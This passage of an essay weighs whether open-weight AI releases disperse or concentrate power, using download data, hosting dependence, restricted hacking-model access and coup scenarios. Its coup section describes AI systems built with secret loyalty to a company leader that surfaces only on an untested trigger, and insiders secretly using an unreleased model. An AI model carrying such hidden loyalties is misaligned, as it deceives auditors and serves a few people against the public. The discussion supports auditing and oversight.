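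According to PPC Land, Meta spent $31.08 billion on equipment and buildings in the second quarter of 2026 and expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion over the year. The spending in that quarter alone would buy about 62,000 servers that can each run Kimi K3.1 Pro, at roughly $500,000 per server. People who download Meta's weights get a model that some of this spending produced, but they don't get the capacity to produce another. Meta also keeps the users of its apps and learns from their behaviour what to improve.

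The usual reply is that people can benefit from a choice of models without being able to train a frontier model themselves. DeepSeek and Moonshot also show that newcomers can train strong models, helped by methods that others have published. This reply addresses concerns about market control well. It is less convincing about decisions on what to build next, such as whether to develop systems that improve themselves, because the companies that can afford the training still make those decisions.

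Widder and her co-authors' second objection is that release can strengthen the company releasing the model. Meta created PyTorch, a free software framework much of the industry uses to build models. Because researchers learn to work in it, Meta can easily absorb outsiders' improvements and hire people who know its tools. A popular open-weight model can give its developer the same advantages, and Altman's 2022 email shows that a developer may also hope to discourage competitors' investors. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that supports open source AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones (*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*).

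Lane goes too far, since the people using a free model presumably benefit too. Users can also escape an open developer's dominance more easily. If Meta changed PyTorch in ways users disliked, the licence would let them continue the old version under another name. Users can do the same with weights, but they would have to pay for further training to keep an abandoned model current. The hosting clauses in Muse Spark Open's licence give Meta some control over the companies best placed to help those users.

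### Races and small groups

If developers publish more, the gaps between them will shrink, and each may feel less able to slow down. Nick Bostrom warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about source code and science could tighten competition just when advanced AI was arriving. A developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed it down. For example, a developer with a 12-month lead can spend six months making its system safe and still finish first. If openness has cut its lead to four months, the same work puts it two months behind.

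Bostrom thought that the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, and that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good in the long term too. His warning applies less to the releases of 2026 than it may seem to. The leading closed developers were already in a tight race, rarely staying ahead of each other for much more than three months, and most open-weight models are too far behind to tighten it much. Release might even reduce the pressure to race, because being first is worth less if others soon get the same model free.

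Release does make it harder to agree on a slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to develop a framework for slowing AI development, according to Platformer. If the leading companies paused for a year after publishing their latest models, any company with enough chips could use the time to train those models further. If they had kept the weights private, competitors would first have to catch up, and a government that wanted to enforce a pause would have fewer companies to supervise.

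Open release could also give small groups abilities that only states had before. This would make power less concentrated in a narrow sense, but hardly anyone would want to release a model that let any five people shut down a power grid. The case for dispersing AI rests on the value of having many people make decisions about their own lives, which doesn't extend to a power to wreck other people's lives. Defenders of release reply that the same model would help the grid's operators, and that only harm beyond what existing tools make possible should count against release. Whether the operators would be ready in time depends on the model and the grid.

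### What people download, and from whom

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues measured concentration among open models using Hugging Face's full download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover about 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. They counted one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Software that automatically fetches old models could still distort the results, so for the main comparisons they counted only downloads of models less than a year old at the time. Four of the nine authors work for Hugging Face.

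| Source of the model | Whole period | August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with no listed affiliation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |

Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of model downloads. Then Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could adapt on a home computer, and thousands of amateurs published their own versions. The share of downloads going to developers outside the largest 20 rose from 20 per cent to more than half. Companies of all kinds accounted for 69 per cent of downloads up to 2022 and 37 per cent in 2025.

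Stable Diffusion is good evidence that publishing a model's weights can let more people take part in developing AI. Outsiders adapted it to make new things that other people wanted, without needing permission or much money. But adapting an image model's style takes far less computing power than improving a frontier language model.

Longpre and colleagues found that concentration began to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek accounted for 9.6 per cent of the most recent year's downloads and Alibaba's Qwen for 4.6 per cent. They see a cycle in which a new technology spreads influence more widely and the leaders of the next wave then concentrate it again.

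The rise was from a low level. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal companies score 0.1. In the study's latest year, the nine largest developers' shares contribute about 0.046 and the rest add at most 0.012, for a total well below the 0.18 above which American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated.

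That figure may be too low. The largest share, 16.4 per cent, belongs to lmstudio-community, a group that converts other developers' models so they run on ordinary computers. The ranking seems to credit these downloads to the group rather than the original developers, so some of them are downloads of Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models. The group also has some influence of its own, because its choices affect which models people can easily run.

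Downloads are also a poor measure of power, because a download of a small search model counts the same as one of a frontier model, and most hosted use isn't counted. Even if the open models in the study are evenly spread, they compete in a market where closed models bring in nearly all the revenue.

### Depending on a few developers and one website

The strongest open-weight models are concentrated among far fewer developers than downloads as a whole. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 14 points higher than the next-best downloadable models, which came from DeepSeek and Z.ai. All three companies are Chinese. Competition between them makes it hard for any one company to impose its terms on users, but they answer to the same government, whose proposed export licences for very large models could affect several of them at once.

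People outside China who depend on these releases have therefore exchanged some dependence on American companies for dependence on Chinese ones. The new dependence is weaker because neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can take back weights that people have already downloaded. American companies can also retrain the models, as Perplexity did with R1, but they can't make Moonshot publish its next model.

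Zuckerberg opposes American restrictions on foreign open models because, he says, such restrictions would centralise AI. But he also wants to keep the export controls that limit foreign developers' access to advanced chips. Platformer points out that these controls help Meta's open models compete with Chinese ones. If the controls work as he hopes, there will be fewer strong models to download. He argues for a balance of power among individuals and companies, but he wants America to stay ahead of other countries.

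Any of these developers can stop releasing open models. OpenAI stopped releasing open language models after 2019 and in 2023 said "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness", according to Chatham House. Meta stopped for four months in 2026. When a developer stops, users keep the model they have, but it becomes outdated. If it was four months behind the best closed model when they downloaded it, it is 16 months behind a year later. Relying on a few companies for open models is therefore a form of concentration, though it gives those companies power only over which models people can get next.

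Developers also download the files mainly from one website, Hugging Face. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia already makes most of the processors that run large models. As owner, it could give better placement to models tuned for its chips, learn early which models are becoming popular, or let support for rival hardware decline. It has reason to make its own processors the easiest choice, though no obvious reason to restrict downloads, since every popular model increases demand for processors. A chip company such as AMD, which signed the July letter, now needs a competitor's website to reach developers.

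Users could respond more easily than they could to a closed developer. The MIT and Apache licences let anyone host copies elsewhere, and Alibaba runs a rival site, ModelScope. If Nvidia treated AMD's customers badly, the files could be moved within days, though users' reviews, links and habits would take longer to move. A government order would be harder to avoid. If the US government told an American-owned site to remove Chinese models, most users wouldn't know where else to look.

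### Restricted access to hacking models

Developers have begun to restrict some abilities even among paying customers. Platformer reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol first to selected security specialists, and that Anthropic had done much the same with Mythos. In September OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

This is a very direct form of concentrated control, because a private company decides who counts as a legitimate defender. A large bank can prove what it does and has staff to fill in the application, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have trouble with both. Lane argues that shared access to open models is important for protecting public systems, such as voting and benefits systems. Under a restricted programme, the officials who run those systems depend on the developer's approval.

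Rationing gives approved defenders a head start, but a developer could preserve that head start and still give up some of its control. It could publish the criteria for approval, let an outside body hear appeals, and reserve places for hospitals and unpaid maintainers. It could also set a date when the restrictions end unless testers find a reason to extend them. Without such rules, outsiders can't tell whether the developer refuses an applicant because of the risk or because the applicant competes with it.

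Governments can also exert this control, as the American government did in June when it withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. In July, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to Platformer, would require companies to be able to shut down misbehaving models. No developer could shut down downloaded copies. This protects users from an oppressive government, but it also prevents a responsible one from stopping a dangerous system.

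### Whether open weights could prevent a seizure of power

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. They describe three ways this could happen, and publishing model weights would affect each differently.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. *Gradual Disempowerment (2025)* explains that this matters even without a coup, because human security forces can refuse orders and a government has to avoid angering the communities they come from. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could help the state stop protests before they grow. Citizens with a good model on their laptops could do little about this, because they would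 lack the drones, the cameras and the legal authority. The state could also use the same open-weight model, without any limits a closed developer might put on surveillance.

The leader of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that armies and ministries then buy. Open weights would help somewhat, because outsiders could test the model more thoroughly and a country could compare models from several developers. But a hidden loyalty might appear only in response to a trigger the testers never try, and the army's copy might differ from the published one. Davidson and his co-authors recommend auditing for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which open release makes easier to find.

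A few people could also get exclusive use of AI that is far better than humans at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking. Wide access is a check on this as long as the public's models are nearly as good. If a minister used AI to break into the electoral commission's computers, the commission could use a comparable model to find the intrusion. Newspapers could check whether evidence was forged, and opposition parties could plan as well as the minister could. Davidson and his co-authors advise AI projects to share their most capable systems with multiple groups for this reason.

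Open release fails as a check on concentrated control if the people seeking control use a model that nobody else has. *AI Behind Closed Doors (2025)* describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system before its release and begin to use it for their own ends. Outsiders would have only the previous generation and might not know that a better one existed. This could happen even if the developer released every model it sells, on time and under the MIT licence.

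A lead of a few months matters more the faster AI is improving. If capability, by some suitable measure, doubles once a year, a group four months ahead has an advantage of about 26 per cent, which its opponents could make up for with more people or computers. If AI is speeding up its own development and capability doubles every month, the same lead gives a sixteenfold advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* adds that a leader could make a temporary lead permanent, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in its favour. Open-weight models that arrive four months behind the leader would therefore be a useful check at today's pace, but a poor one if capability were doubling every month.

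Zuckerberg's own proposals could both reduce and increase concentrated control. He wants people to have personal AI, with a private mode that even Meta can't read, so that government cannot dominate them. But he also wants developers to give the American government unfinished versions of their new models, and suggests the government may need to use the most advanced systems for a time before the public can. He intends this for repairing critical networks, but it would also give the people in charge of the army and the police a stronger model than anyone else outside the companies had, and his essay contains no safeguard against their misusing it.

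Open weights could also help someone attempt a coup. A general in a small country might be unable to buy advanced AI from a company that checks its customers, but he could download a model and adapt it. The officers opposing him could do the same, but the side that already controlled a data centre would gain more. Wide access therefore protects best against a seizure of power when courts, agencies and opposition groups have their own computers and staff who know how to use the models.

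### Other ways to limit concentrated control

*The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a blog post criticising Zuckerberg's essay, objects that he offers only two options: a few people control superintelligence, or Meta distributes it to everyone. Governments could also require independent audits, make companies liable for harm and fund public research, and some of these measures address problems that open release doesn't.

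Competition law can address control over chips and customers, which releasing model weights does not change. Authorities could let Nvidia buy Hugging Face on condition that it treats rival chips equally, or stop a cloud company from tying its computers to its own models. But the law is slow. The American government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a decision on remedies in September 2025. The leading AI model can be replaced several times in five years. Much of the concentration also comes from the high cost of training rather than from illegal conduct.

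Public computing capacity addresses that cost. The signatories of the July letter ask for it, along with shared datasets and evaluation tools. Public programmes like those in India and Switzerland are unlikely to produce a rival at the frontier, but they could support several capable smaller developers and let universities test the models that companies release. They also let a government decide who gets computing time, so applicants need protection from political favouritism.

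Outside oversight can cover models that a company keeps secret. Meta's independent directors are a limited example. Zuckerberg controls about 61 per cent of the company's votes, according to *The Man Who Cannot Be Overruled Wants to Talk About Balance (2026)*, and the directors review releases, not everything that staff do with unreleased models. Stronger oversight would require a developer to tell an outside body when it has a much more capable system, keep logs of who uses it and for what, and ensure that no executive can use it alone. An inspector who can read those logs could notice a plot that people who download released models would not see. If the plotters are in the government, an inspector who reports to them is no protection, so legislators, courts or inspectors in more than one country would need to see the logs too.
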